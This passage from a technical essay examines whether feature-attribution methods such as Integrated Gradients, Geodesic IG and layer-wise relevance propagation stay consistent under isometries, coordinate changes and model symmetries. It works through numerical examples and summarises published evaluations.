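A path can depend on the model without depending on the axes. *IG2* (2024) starts at the input and repeatedly steps along a gradient to bring the model's internal representation closer to that of a reference input. The gradient turns with the space, so this path meets the condition if each step follows the gradient itself and the reference input moves too. If the steps used only the signs of the gradient's entries, the path would depend on the axes. The path in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* depends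 on the model through the metric instead.

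## Which metric, and which isometries it has

What the axiom requires depends on the metric, because a map is an isometry only relative to a metric. Most metrics have no isometry except the identity, the map that leaves every point in place, so every method satisfies the axiom under them. But one metric has so many isometries that IG fails the axiom on the model x₁ + x₂.

### Raw features

The usual choice is the Euclidean metric on the features in their recorded units. For a table of patients, this treats one year of age as the same length as one millimetre of mercury (mmHg) of blood pressure. This equivalence is arbitrary, but the rotations depend on it. A quarter turn replaces a difference of one year with a difference of 1 mmHg. If we record age in months, the same map turns a difference of 12 months into 1 mmHg, so it is no longer an isometry. Shifts and sign flips are isometries in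 any units, but whether swaps and rotations are isometries depends on how the units of different features are equated.

The exchange rate also affects the attributions. Suppose a risk score adds 2 points per year of age and 1 point per mmHg, and a patient is 10 years and 20 mmHg above the baseline. IG gives each feature 20 points in any units. But for the direction in which a patient gains 1 mmHg with each year of age, IG gives 45 points with age in years and 30.2 with age in months. The results differ because the formula uses a vector of length 1, and the length of a vector that mixes the two features depends on the units.

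Dividing each feature by its standard deviation removes the units, but the features' relative weights in the distance then depend on the dataset. A one-year age difference adds more to the distance in a clinic where all the patients are about the same age than in one where ages vary widely.

Pixels at least share a unit, so swapping two of them makes sense. Rotations are harder to interpret. If two pixels are both white, with value 1, rotating their plane by 45 degrees gives them the values 0 and 1.41, and 1.41 is brighter than white. We could exclude such cases by taking the space to be the cube of valid images, in which every pixel lies between 0 and 1. The only isometries of this cube reorder the pixels, replace some pixel values x with 1 − x, or do both. These all map axes to axes, so IG's ordinary list of attributions is enough to satisfy the axiom if we transform the baseline too.

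### Spaces with a known geometry

For some kinds of data, geometry or physics suggests a metric, and mathematicians know its isometries:

| Space | Isometries |
|---|---|
| sphere, in any dimension | rotations and reflections that fix the centre |
| hyperbolic half-plane | sideways shifts, reflections in vertical lines, scaling from a point on the boundary line, inversions in semicircles centred on that line, and combinations of these |
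| positive-definite matrices | these include P → APAᵀ for any invertible matrix A, and P → P⁻¹ |
| atoms in three dimensions | the same rotation, reflection or shift for every atom, and swaps of atoms |

Hyperbolic space is negatively curved and suits data that branch like a tree. Its two-dimensional version can be drawn as the half-plane of points (x, y) with y above 0, where the metric divides the ordinary length of an arrow starting at (x, y) by y. Doubling both coordinates is an isometry under this metric, though not in the flat plane, because it doubles both the arrow's ordinary length and the y it is divided by. For example, the distance from (0, 1) to (0, 2) equals the distance from (0, 2) to (0, 4).

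Positive-definite matrices include most covariance matrices, such as those that describe how the signals from several electrodes vary together. The isometries in the table belong to the affine-invariant metric, in which the squared length of a small change dP at P is the trace of (P⁻¹dP)². Mixing or rescaling the signals with a matrix A changes their covariance matrix from P to APAᵀ, which is an isometry of this metric if A is invertible. For example, doubling one electrode's amplification multiplies its variance by 4 and its covariances with the others by 2. The axiom therefore requires attributions that don't depend on the amplification, provided the model and baseline allow for it. Under the Euclidean metric on the matrix entries, P → APAᵀ is an isometry only when A is a rotation or reflection, so the axiom no longer covers amplification.

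A 1 × 1 positive-definite matrix is a positive number p, and a small change dp has length |dp|/p. Multiplying by a positive constant is an isometry, so this metric solves the problem of units for features that are always positive, such as age and blood pressure. Taking logarithms turns the metric into the ordinary flat one, so RIG becomes IG applied to the logarithms of the features. For the model x₁x₂ with baseline (1, 1) and input (2, 4), IG gives (2.5, 4.5) on the raw features but about (2.33, 4.67) on their logarithms. The metric also rules out a baseline of zero, because zero is infinitely far from every positive number.

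The positions of N atoms form a point in a flat space of 3N dimensions. That space has many more isometries than the table lists, because most of its rotations mix one atom's coordinates with another's. For a water molecule, which has three atoms, specifying a rotation and shift of the nine-dimensional space takes 45 numbers, but specifying a rotation and shift of the molecule takes only 6. The flat metric doesn't imply that only movements of the whole molecule matter, so someone has to make that choice.

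IG can handle these movements without rotated directions if we sum the attributions for each atom's three coordinates. This sum is the dot product of the atom's displacement from the baseline and its average gradient. Rotating both vectors together changes the three attributions but not their sum.

### Metrics learned from data

Images have no textbook geometry, so Zaher and colleagues learned one for their method, Manifold IG. They trained a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called its latent vector, and a decoder turns such lists back into images. The metric comes from the decoder:

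1. Let J be the decoder's Jacobian, the table of how fast each pixel changes with each latent coordinate.
2. A small latent step v then changes the image by Jv.
3. Define the length of v as the ordinary length of Jv. In matrix form, the metric is JᵀJ.

Pulling the metric back through the decoder makes a latent path as long as the sequence of images it produces, measured in pixel values. To find a geodesic, the method adjusts a chain of latent points to minimize the sum of squared differences between successive images.

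Zaher and colleagues had to adapt the training to the method. Autoencoders reproduce plain black images poorly, so they added black and white images to the training data to get usable baselines. They also trained the classifiers on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original photographs.

Manifold IG also had lower infidelity, which is the error in using attributions to predict how the output responds to changes in the input. Infidelity fell from 7.65 for IG to 1.86 for Manifold IG on pet photographs, and from 15.26 to 3.46 on flowers. On a similarity scale where 1 means an unchanged heatmap, Manifold IG scored between 0.86 and 0.91 on the pet photographs under attacks that make one heatmap imitate another, while IG scored between 0.36 and 0.48.

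Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution*, later compared eight methods, including Manifold IG, on three datasets and three classifiers. They revealed the pixels of each image in order of attribution, then removed them in the same order, and scored each method by the difference between the areas under the two curves of model confidence. Manifold IG scored below plain IG in eight of the nine settings. It also scored below Enhanced IG, which follows a straight line between latent vectors, in eight of the nine. These results don't contradict the robustness results, because the test measures something else and the classifiers were not trained on reconstructions. But they don't suggest that following the curvature helps to rank pixels.

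Their own method, Manifold-Aligned Guided IG, scored best in eight of the nine settings. It applies Guided IG's rule to the latent coordinates instead of the pixels, decodes each step, and integrates the pixel gradients along the resulting images. It does not use a geodesic.

Manifold-Aligned Guided IG depends on the choice of axes, as Guided IG does. If we rotate the latent space and make the decoder undo the rotation first, the decoder can produce the same images, and their distances along the surface do not change. Manifold IG's geodesics therefore pass through the same images as before. Manifold-Aligned Guided IG, the more successful method, makes less use of the geometry. It chooses among latent coordinates, so the rotation may change its path.

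### Most metrics have no isometries

An isometry of a learned image space must rearrange the realistic images while preserving every distance along the surface. Mirroring the images is a plausible candidate, since pets face left about as often as right, but a trained decoder has small irregularities, and even a slight difference between its left-facing and right-facing cats would keep mirroring from being an exact isometry.

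A theorem David Ebin published in 1970 makes this precise for closed manifolds, which are finite in extent and have no edge. In the version given in *Controlled Riemannian rigidity* (Chirvasitu, 2026), the metrics whose only isometry is the identity form an open and dense set if the manifold has at least two dimensions. "Dense" means that an arbitrarily small change to any metric, even a perfect sphere's, can remove all its other isometries, and "open" means that no sufficiently small further change brings one back. One-dimensional loops are an exception because sliding every point the same distance around a loop always preserves distances.

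On a globe, the proof starts by adding a tiny bump so that one point is more strongly curved than any other. Isometries preserve curvature, so they must all fix this point, which leaves only rotations about it and reflections through it. Distorting the metric along a small circle around the point, in an irregular pattern that no rotation or reflection preserves, rules these out. Any remaining isometry fixes the point and every direction at it, and on a connected space only the identity does that. In higher dimensions the argument needs several such steps. Chirvasitu notes that Ebin did not explain in the original proof how to make one of these distortions while keeping the spheres around the point intact, and supplies a construction that does this. Mounoud (2014), in *Metrics without isometries are generic*, extended the result to metrics like those of relativity, in which a nonzero vector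 can have length zero.

If the identity is the only isometry, the axiom reduces to A(p, u, F) = A(p, u, F), which every method satisfies. Costanza and Simpson define RIG on compact connected manifolds, which is where Ebin's theorem applies when they have no edge. So on most of the spaces for which they designed the axiom, it requires nothing. (Two different spaces can still have a distance-preserving map between them, but the axiom covers only maps from a space to itself.)

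The theorem does not prove that a particular decoder's metric has no isometries, because latent spaces are usually infinite in extent and decoders produce only some of the possible metrics. Still, an exact isometry would be surprising unless someone had built it into the decoder. Chirvasitu also proves that if a metric on a compact connected manifold must respect a compact group of symmetries, a generic such metric has no other isometries. This result requires that every symmetry except the identity moves every point, and that the space still has at least two dimensions when points related by a symmetry are treated as the same point. Mirroring photographs fails the first condition because it leaves a left-right symmetric picture unchanged.

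One could relax the axiom so that a map that nearly preserves distances must nearly preserve attributions. The relaxed axiom would apply to learned metrics, but it would need a tolerance, which the published axiom does not include.

### Metrics from the model

Geodesic IG, which Sina Salek and Joseph Enguehard describe in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, takes its metric from the model being explained. The length of a small step is the size of the change it causes in the model's output. The matrix is again JᵀJ, but J is now the model's gradient, written as a row. The method is meant to avoid steep regions, where IG can collect large attributions that cancel each other.

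This metric has a serious defect when there are two or more features. The length of a path is the total amount by which the output rises and falls along it, so a step that leaves the output unchanged has length zero, and distinct points can be at distance zero from each other. Any path on which the output never reverses direction is a shortest path, and there are usually many. For x₁x₂ from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the diagonal is a shortest path and gives attributions (½, ½), but raising x₁ first is also shortest and gives (0, 1), as is raising x₂ first, which gives (1, 0).

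Salek and Enguehard claim that Geodesic IG satisfies the 2017 symmetry axiom, which requires equal credit for interchangeable features with equal values. Their argument works if there is only one shortest path, because swapping the two features must then leave that path unchanged. The product model shows that the argument fails when the shortest path is not unique.

They also propose an axiom called No-Cancellation Completeness, which requires the absolute values of the attributions to sum to the absolute change in output. Their main theorem states that a path satisfies the axiom if and only if it is a geodesic of their metric. The linear model 2x₁ − x₂ is a counterexample. Every path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives the attributions 2 and −1, whose absolute values sum to 3, but the output changes by only 1. The straight line is a shortest path because the output rises steadily along it. The published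 proof assumes that a geodesic always follows the gradient, but a path that follows the gradient from (0, 0) leads towards (2, −1) and never reaches (1, 1).

In practice, the method avoids the defect by using other measures of length. For small problems, it links sampled points to their neighbours, weights each link by its ordinary length times the steepness along it, and finds the path with the smallest total weight. For images, it bends the straight line away from steep regions. On 100 photographs, hiding the pixels with the highest attributions from this method lowered the classifier's confidence more than hiding those with the highest attributions from IG, with a score of 0.27 against 0.21. Each explanation took about 14 minutes, compared with one second for IG. Martino and Tschiatschek later found that, on all six classifiers, the size of the attributions from their own method, FRInGe,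 matched changes in the model's confidence better than with Geodesic IG.

A metric can also combine geometry from the data with geometry from the model. *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (Pegios, Feragen and colleagues, 2026) pulls a metric back through both a decoder and a classifier, and uses it to find paths to altered inputs that would receive a different prediction.

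The isometries of the model's own metric include every smooth, invertible symmetry of the model. This is a short deduction:

1. Let s be such a symmetry, so that F(s(x)) = F(x) for every x.
2. Take a small step v from x. The map s turns it into the step ds(v) from s(x).
3. The output is the same at corresponding points, so both steps change it by the same amount.
4. The metric uses only these changes, so it gives both steps the same length. The inner product of two steps is the product of their changes, so it stays the same too.

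The map (x₁, x₂) → (2x₁, x₂/2) is a symmetry of the product model. It stretches one axis and shrinks the other, but it is an isometry of the model's metric.

This makes the axiom too strong. Take F = x₁ + x₂ at (3, 1), with baseline (0, 0), where every path gives the attributions (3, 1). Now consider the map

s(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − q, x₂ + q), where q = (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ + x₂ − 4)/4

The map s preserves the sum, so it is a symmetry of the model. It leaves the input and the baseline in place because q is zero at both. But a small step along x₁ from the input increases q by the size of the step, so s turns that step into one along x₂. The axiom therefore requires equal credit for the two features, although one changed three times as much as the other. IG and Geodesic IG both fail this requirement.

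Salek and Enguehard mention that the zero lengths can be removed by adding a small multiple ε of the Euclidean metric, which gives JᵀJ + εI. With ε = 1, distances are measured along the surface whose height is the model's output. The added term also removes most of the unwanted isometries. At (1, 1), a step of (1, 0) changes the product model's output by 1, so its squared length is 1 + ε. The stretching map turns it into a step of (2, 0) at (2, ½), which also changes the output by 1 but has squared length 1 + 4ε. A symmetry of the model already preserves JᵀJ, so it is an isometry of the new metric only if it also preserves Euclidean distances. Swapping the two features preserves them, so it is still an isometry.

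The extra term does not guarantee a unique shortest path. If a symmetric model has a tall, narrow hill on the diagonal between baseline and input, the shortest paths go around it, one on each side. These paths are mirror images, and choosing only one can give the two features unequal credit.

The extra term also makes the metric depend on units again, since measuring age in months instead of years changes the Euclidean part. In FRInGe, Martino and Tschiatschek derive the metric from the classifier's probabilities for all classes, and add a Euclidean term for stability and terms that favour smooth images. They acknowledge that the resulting path similarly depends on how the input is represented. The smoothness terms compare neighbouring pixels, so mirroring an image preserves them but scrambling its pixels does not.

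## Hidden layers and equivalent coordinate systems

The isometries considered so far map a space to itself, but an isometry can also connect two descriptions of the same space. Hyperbolic networks commonly use one of two descriptions, and a network can be converted from one to the other without changing its outputs. Xiong and colleagues require that the explanation of the original input also stay the same, and call this Geometric Representation Invariance.

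### Two descriptions of hyperbolic space

The Poincaré ball represents hyperbolic space as the inside of a ball, where distances grow without limit towards the edge. The Lorentz hyperboloid represents it as a bowl-shaped surface in a space with one extra coordinate. For curvature −1, the isometry between them sends a point x of the ball to the point with extra coordinate (1 + |x|²)/(1 − |x|²) and other coordinates 2x/(1 − |x|²). For example, (¼, ¼) becomes (9/7, 4/7, 4/7).

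A hyperbolic network often has to bring a hidden point back into flat space, where ordinary layers can process it. The logarithmic map does this by replacing the point with an arrow that leads to it from the centre. In the ball, this only multiplies x by artanh(|x|)/|x|. For x = (¼, ¼) this factor is about 1.045, so the arrow is v = (0.261, 0.261). Going through the hyperboloid gives the same arrow in two multiplications, first by 16/7 to convert the coordinates and then by about 0.457.

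Geometric Representation Invariance is a special case of implementation invariance. IG on the original input satisfies it because the two versions of the network have the same input gradients.

### Why relevance propagation can fail

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score, called relevance, backwards through the network. If a neuron computes 3x₁ + 2x₂ at (2, 1), the basic rule splits the neuron's relevance between the two inputs in proportion to their contributions, 6 to 2. Sarpong and Commey describe one variant that adds a small constant to the denominator for stability and another that gives extra weight to positive contributions. An explanation takes about as long to compute as one gradient.

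LRP's results depend on the intermediate steps, as the earlier pair of equivalent ReLU networks showed. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) gives an extreme example, using a rule that follows only positive contributions. Inserting a layer with two neurons whose contributions cancel leaves the output unchanged but moves nearly all the relevance to parts of the image that have no connection to the output.

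Multiplication causes a similar problem. If we split relevance equally between the two factors of every product, computing abc as (ab)c gives a, b and c shares of ¼, ¼ and ½, while a(bc) gives them ½, ¼ and ¼. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) proves that LRP's rules for layers that multiply two inputs violate implementation invariance. Xiong and colleagues show that, for factors above 1, only one continuous, symmetric local rule doesn't depend on how the factors are grouped. It splits relevance in proportion to the factors' logarithms, so it is undefined for negative numbers and of little use inside a network.

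The logarithmic map is also a product, of a vector x and a number that depends on its length. The "half" rule sends half the relevance to the vector and half to the number. It then divides the number's half among the coordinates in proportion to their squares, since the squares determine the length:

Rᵢ(x) = ½ Rᵢ(v) + ½ · (xᵢ²/|x|²) · (total relevance)

On the route through the hyperboloid the rule applies twice, which changes the weights from ½ and ½ to ¼ and ¾.

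Xiong and colleagues put numbers into this for the point x = (¼, ¼) and an output proportional to v₁, scaled to equal 1 there. All the relevance arrives at v₁, so R(v) = (1, 0). The two squares are equal, so each coordinate gets half of the number's share:

| Route | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| ball | ½ + ½ · ½ = ¾ | ½ · ½ = ¼ |
| hyperboloid | ¼ + ¾ · ½ = ⅝ | ¾ · ½ = ⅜ |

Both rows sum to 1, so checking the total would not reveal the problem. Splitting the multiplication into more and more steps would push the result towards (½, ½). IG on these two features with baseline (0, 0) gives about (0.985, 0.015) for either route. The second feature affects the output only by changing the length of x, which matters little so close to the centre.

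### The radial-all rule

Xiong and colleagues propose the radial-all rule, which gives all the relevance to the vector and none to the number. Each coordinate of x receives the relevance of the corresponding coordinate of v. Passing relevance back unchanged twice gives the same result as doing so once, so both routes give (1, 0).

They compare it with a family of rules that give a fixed share η to the vector and divide the rest by squares. Applying such a rule twice leaves the vector with a share of η², so the two routes agree for every input only if η² = η, and η must be 0 or 1. To exclude 0, they also require that a step that does nothing should not redistribute relevance. The logarithmic map in the ball becomes the identity as the curvature approaches zero, but the rule with η = 0 still redistributes relevance in that limit. Radial-all, with η = 1, is therefore the only rule in the family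 that meets both requirements. The result does not cover rules whose split depends on the input.

Radial-all achieves this consistency by leaving out a real influence. In the example, setting the second feature to zero lowers the output by about 2%. At (0.7, 0.7), near the edge of the ball, doing so would lower the output by 54%, but radial-all would still assign the second feature an attribution of zero.

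An alternative is canonization, which *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) describes as rewriting a network in a standard form before explaining it. If everyone converted hyperbolic networks to the ball first, even the half rule would give consistent answers in this example, but those answers would depend on choosing the ball as the standard.

Xiong and colleagues also tested whether the explanations identify the inputs that matter. They ranked pixels, or electrodes in recordings from inside the skull (sEEG), by attribution. The removal score is the average drop in the predicted class's probability as the top-ranked inputs are removed, so higher is better. The retention score is the average drop when only the top-ranked inputs remain, so lower is better.

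| Method | MNIST removal / retention | sEEG removal / retention | CIFAR-10 removal / retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radial-all | 0.670 / −0.003 | 0.313 / −0.111 | 0.637 / 0.277 |
| Half | 0.562 / 0.063 | 0.310 / −0.106 | 0.588 / 0.505 |
| Gradient times input | 0.410 / 0.202 | 0.303 / −0.113 | 0.703 / 0.547 |
| IG | 0.664 / 0.000 | 0.309 / −0.113 | 0.683 / 0.495 |
| Random order | 0.193 / 0.193 | 0.057 / 0.058 | 0.664 / 0.663 |

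Radial-all clearly beats the half rule on MNIST digits and small CIFAR-10 photographs, but its advantage over IG on MNIST is marginal. On the brain recordings, the differences between the four methods are far smaller than the uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, radial-all has by far the best retention score, but its removal score is below that of a random order. Removing random pixels already does so much damage there that the removal score may be a poor measure of the explanations.

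Invariance does not explain these rankings well. Like IG, gradient times input automatically satisfies Geometric Representation Invariance, yet it scores worse than the half rule on MNIST. Radial-all's clearest advantage over IG is speed. Radial-all and IG took 0.5 versus 42 milliseconds per MNIST image, 5 versus 94 per brain recording, and 16 versus 66 per CIFAR-10 image.

### Hidden activations as inputs

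IG is guaranteed to be unaffected by changes of hidden coordinates only when it explains the original input. Researchers also want to know how much each part of a hidden layer contributed. In that case, the input is the layer's activations (the numbers it outputs), and the model F is the part of the network after that layer.

Suppose the point (¼, ¼) in the earlier example is a hidden activation. In the ball's coordinates, IG gives (0.985, 0.015), as before. If we instead describe the point by its last two hyperboloid coordinates, (4/7, 4/7), IG gives about (1.030, −0.030). Both calculations use the centre as the baseline, and their straight-line paths pass through the same points of hyperbolic space. But increasing the second coordinate raises the output slightly in the ball and lowers it slightly on the hyperboloid, so its attribution changes sign. RIG would give matching values because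 it uses only the metric, provided we also use the isometry to map the baseline and the reported directions.

### Do hidden activations have a preferred basis?

In transformers, the networks behind most language models, each layer reads from and adds to a vector called the residual stream. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) explains why the individual coordinates of this vector should have no special meaning. Every layer reads and writes through a matrix, so rotating the whole stream and adjusting the matrices to compensate doesn't change the output. If the layers after a given point originally compute F from the stream, then after a rotation s they compute F∘s⁻¹, which is the moved model in the isometry axiom.

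The coordinates of real models don't look arbitrary. Tim Dettmers found coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than any others. Elhage and colleagues found 20 to 60 such outlier coordinates in a typical layer of a model with 1,280 coordinates. They also measured the kurtosis of the activations, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher if extreme values are common. It should be about 3 if features point in random directions. It was far higher in the model's original coordinates, but fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the coordinates.

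"Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream" rules out the network's normalisation step as the cause of the preferred coordinates and finds strong evidence against rounding errors. Models trained with random rotations between the layers and the residual stream performed as well as the original, so transformers don't need the preferred coordinates. The main suspected cause is Adam, a training algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight separately.

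Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested this by training the same small language model twice. With Adam, the kurtosis exceeded the normal value by more than 100. With ordinary gradient descent plus momentum, it stayed near the normal value, although training took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) explains that Adam depends on the coordinate system because it squares each entry of the gradient, and squaring the entries of a rotated vector does not give the rotated squares. Reordering the entries or flipping their signs does not cause this problem, and these are also the rotations and reflections that preserve the numbers in IG's list. Singh trained copies of a transformer that computed the same function but differed by a rotation inside each attention head,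 a component that selects which words to draw information from. The copies remained equivalent with gradient descent, but with Adam the matrices that determine attention ended up 56% apart.

Even when some coordinates are preferred, they need not have the same meaning in every model. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared nine copies of the language model Pythia-70m, trained from different random starting points. The rotations that best aligned one copy's residual stream with another's were statistically indistinguishable from random ones.

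de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, used a more sensitive comparison on 12 language models. They matched each coordinate of one model to the most similar coordinate of another, then measured the correlation on new sentences. It averaged 0.27 for the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap is small, but it had the same sign in all 12 pairs of models. The original axes also matched linguistic features and human brain responses better than random ones did. But the best rotation that de Varda and colleagues could find did much better than the original axes in every comparison.

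I think the two results are compatible, because a test of whether the overall rotation looks random could easily miss a preference this weak. But for the neurons inside a layer that apply a function such as ReLU to each number separately, the axes are special by construction, because a rotation there generally changes what the network computes. Even in the residual stream, a normalisation step with a separate scale for each coordinate limits the freedom to rotate, as *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) points out.

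A preferred basis is compatible with isometry invariance. If one coordinate responds to French text, the axiom only requires the matching direction in the moved model to get the same attribution. Evidence for a preferred basis is relevant to choosing which directions to report. In the residual stream, the original axes are a slightly better choice than random ones, but there is little reason to expect them to be the best. Apollo Research's coordinate-consistency axiom, which treats all orthonormal coordinates alike, therefore suits the residual stream better than it does neurons.

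### Carrying the metric along

Rotation is only one way to change hidden coordinates. We can also stretch the activations and compensate in the next layer. Stretching does not preserve Euclidean length, but it becomes an isometry if we transform the metric along with the coordinates, so that every step keeps its old length.

Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, tested the difference this makes. Picozzi measures a small change in a language model's activations by how much it changes the probabilities of the next word. This gives a matrix G, which plays the role of the metric. Like the metric of Geodesic IG, G gives little or no length to directions that barely affect the output, so Picozzi adds a multiple of a reference metric R, normally the Euclidean one. The direction that most efficiently raises some chosen quantity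 is then

(G + αR)⁻¹q

where q is the gradient of that quantity and α sets the weight of the reference metric.

A two-dimensional example shows why R must be transformed along with the coordinates. Let q = (1, 1) and α = 1, and let G give squared length 1 to the first axis and 0 to the second. The formula gives (½, 1). Doubling the first coordinate changes the gradient to (½, 1) and reduces the squared length of a unit step along the first axis from 1 to ¼ in both G and R. The formula then gives (1, 1), which is (½, 1) in the old coordinates, the same as before. If we instead reset R to the Euclidean metric of the new coordinates, the formula gives (0.4, 1), which is (0.2, 1) in the old ones.

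Picozzi made this comparison on Pythia-410M with 12 prompts and several strengths of stretching. When the reference metric moved with the coordinates, the directions agreed to within a relative error of 7.4 × 10⁻¹³. When Picozzi reset it, the median error was 1.23, larger than the original vector. Resetting would have made no difference under a pure rotation, because a rotation preserves the Euclidean metric.

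Transforming R along with the coordinates makes the results consistent, but it does not justify the original choice of R. Someone who started with the stretched coordinates would consider the Euclidean metric in those coordinates natural, and transforming it back to the original coordinates would give a metric different from R. Picozzi therefore calls the reference a modelling choice.

The metric was also useful for judging the importance of hidden features. In 303 tests, Picozzi switched off learned features of the activations one at a time. The length of the resulting change under G had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the change in the model's predictions, compared with 0.896 for how strongly the feature was active. However, attribution patching, a common method that multiplies a gradient by a change in activation, was better at predicting the size of a feature's effect on one chosen quantity.

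### Input gradients and parameter gradients

Gradients with respect to the network's weights are less reliable than gradients with respect to its input. A model with one input and two weights, f(x) = abx, shows why. With a = 2, b = 3 and x = 1, the gradient is 6 for the input, 3 for a and 2 for b. If we change the weights to a = 20 and b = 0.3, the function is still 6x and the input gradient is still 6. But the gradient for a falls to 0.3 and the gradient for b rises to 20, so b, which looked less important than a, now looks far more important.

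Kim (2026) shows in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that the same thing happens in transformers. An attention head multiplies two sets of weights, called queries and keys, so multiplying one by c and dividing the other by c does not change the output. Engineers often use the size of the gradient to decide which heads to remove. Kim proves that this rescaling can produce any ranking of the heads, as long as the gradients are not zero.

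In 66 tests on language classifiers, rescaling typically changed two of the three heads with the largest gradients. In the worst case, Kim used the rankings from before and after rescaling to choose 22 heads to remove from a film review classifier. The two selections differed in four heads, and accuracy after removal was 50.92% with one and 94.84% with the other, although the original and rescaled classifiers had made identical predictions before any heads were removed.

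This matters even when nobody deliberately rescales a model. Some methods for compressing networks shift scale from one set of weights to another, and the eight public models that Kim checked already had slightly unbalanced weights. Gradients with respect to hidden activations have the same weakness whenever the rewriting changes the coordinates of those activations.

Isometry invariance would not catch this failure. If we rotate a head's queries and keys together, their gradients rotate too and keep their lengths, so a ranking by gradient size stays the same. Rescaling can change the ranking, but it is not an isometry of the weights. One remedy is to multiply the size of each set of weights by the size of its gradient. In the small example, this gives 6 for both a and b before and after the change. Another remedy is to balance the paired weights before measuring. With either remedy, the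 top three heads were the same before and after rescaling in all 66 tests. Kim warns that even when the same heads are selected both times, removing them can still harm accuracy.

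## Models and inputs that have a symmetry

To check isometry invariance for an ordinary model, a researcher has to build the moved model F∘s⁻¹ and explain it as well. If s is a symmetry of the model, the moved model is the same as the original, so the researcher can explain the original at the inputs p and s(p) and measure how far apart the two explanations are. Many networks have such symmetries by design. For example, a network that classifies molecules usually gives the same answer whatever order the file lists the atoms in.

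### A score for equivariance

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, turned this comparison into a score. They consider a finite group G of symmetries, meaning a set that contains the inverse of each member and the result of applying any two members in turn. The rotations of a picture by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group. If e(x) is the heatmap for the input x, the equivariance score is

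Equiv(e, x) = (1/|G|) · Σ cos( e(gx), g e(x) )

where the sum runs over every g in G, and |G| is the number of members. Each term explains the transformed input, transforms the explanation of the original input, and compares the two. The comparison uses cosine similarity, the dot product of the two heatmaps divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 if the heatmaps agree up to a positive factor, since the overall scale of a heatmap rarely matters.

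For example, F = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ doesn't change when its features are swapped. At (1, 3), with baseline (0, 0), the output is 7, and the method that raises x₁ first gives the explanation (1, 6). At (3, 1) it gives (3, 4), whereas swapping the first explanation gives (6, 1). The cosine similarity of these two is 0.72. The identity, the group's other member, contributes 1, so the score is the mean, 0.86. It is this high even though the feature with value 1 gets 1 at the first input and 4 at the second. IG gives (2.5, 4.5) and (4.5, 2.5) at the two inputs, so its score is 1.

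Some explanations, such as a list of the training examples that most influenced a prediction, have no positions to move. For these, Crabbé and van der Schaar define an invariance score, which compares e(gx) with e(x) itself.

They prove that IG always scores 1 on a symmetric model under two conditions:

- Every member of the group leaves the baseline unchanged.
- Every member only reorders the entries of the input.

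The first condition is the earlier repair, which keeps the baseline fixed and allows only isometries that leave it unchanged. The second excludes rotations that would mix IG's attributions through the cross terms described earlier. The same conditions suffice for methods that replace one feature at a time with its baseline value and record the drop in output. The plain gradient needs neither condition and scores 1 for any group of rotations and reflections.

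The score is consistent with the isometry axiom for reorderings but not for sign flips. For F = x² with baseline 0, IG gives an attribution of 4 at both x = 2 and x = −2, as the axiom requires. But computing the score involves flipping the heatmap along with the input, so the attribution at x = −2 is compared with −4, and the cosine similarity is −1. Averaged with the identity's 1, this gives IG a score of 0 even though it satisfies the axiom. For groups with sign flips, one should therefore compare the attributions without flipping them.

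### Which methods passed

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested networks for seven datasets:

| Data | Transformations | Network | Test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| heartbeat recordings (ECG) | shifts in time, with the end wrapping round | convolutional | 1,000 |
| molecules (Mutagenicity) | reorderings of the atoms | graph | 433 |
| 3D objects as 1,000 points each (ModelNet40) | reorderings of the points | Deep Set | 1,000 |
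| film reviews (IMDb) | reorderings of the words | bag of words | 500 |
| pictures of clothes (FashionMNIST) | shifts across and down | convolutional | 500 |
| photographs (CIFAR100) | quarter turns and reflections | WideResNet | 500 |
| photographs (STL10) | quarter turns and reflections | WideResNet | 500 |

The first five networks are exactly symmetric. The clothing pictures needed a margin of 10 black pixels on each side so that a shift never cut off part of a garment. A thousand points have too many orderings to check, so the researchers drew 50 random reorderings of each object and molecule.

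On the exactly symmetric networks, any score below 1 is due to the explanation method. Gradient SHAP and Feature Permutation failed because the group does not leave their baselines unchanged. Gradient SHAP averages gradients between the input and randomly chosen baselines, and Feature Permutation replaces a feature's value with a random substitute. In five example failures on the clothing pictures, the similarity between Gradient SHAP's heatmaps before and after a shift ranged from 0.06 to 0.21, although the predictions were the same. IG with an all-zero baseline meets both conditions on these networks.

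Sampling noise probably causes part of Gradient SHAP's failure. If the baselines come from a distribution that the group leaves unchanged, the exact average over all baselines is equivariant, because shifting the input has the same effect as shifting every baseline the other way. A finite sample only approximates this average, so more samples should raise the score.

Methods that rank training examples by their effect on the training loss were invariant in every case. Methods that use the activations of a hidden layer, including detectors for concepts such as "has a foot", were invariant only if that layer was invariant.

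An explanation can get a perfect score without being informative. A method that returns the input picture as its own heatmap, for example, scores 1 for every reordering without using the model. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore offer the score as one test among several. The score also differs from the older sensitivity test, which measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. On heartbeat recordings, inputs with higher sensitivity tended to have lower equivariance, but the correlation was only −0.23 to −0.62, depending on the method.

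### Nearly symmetric networks

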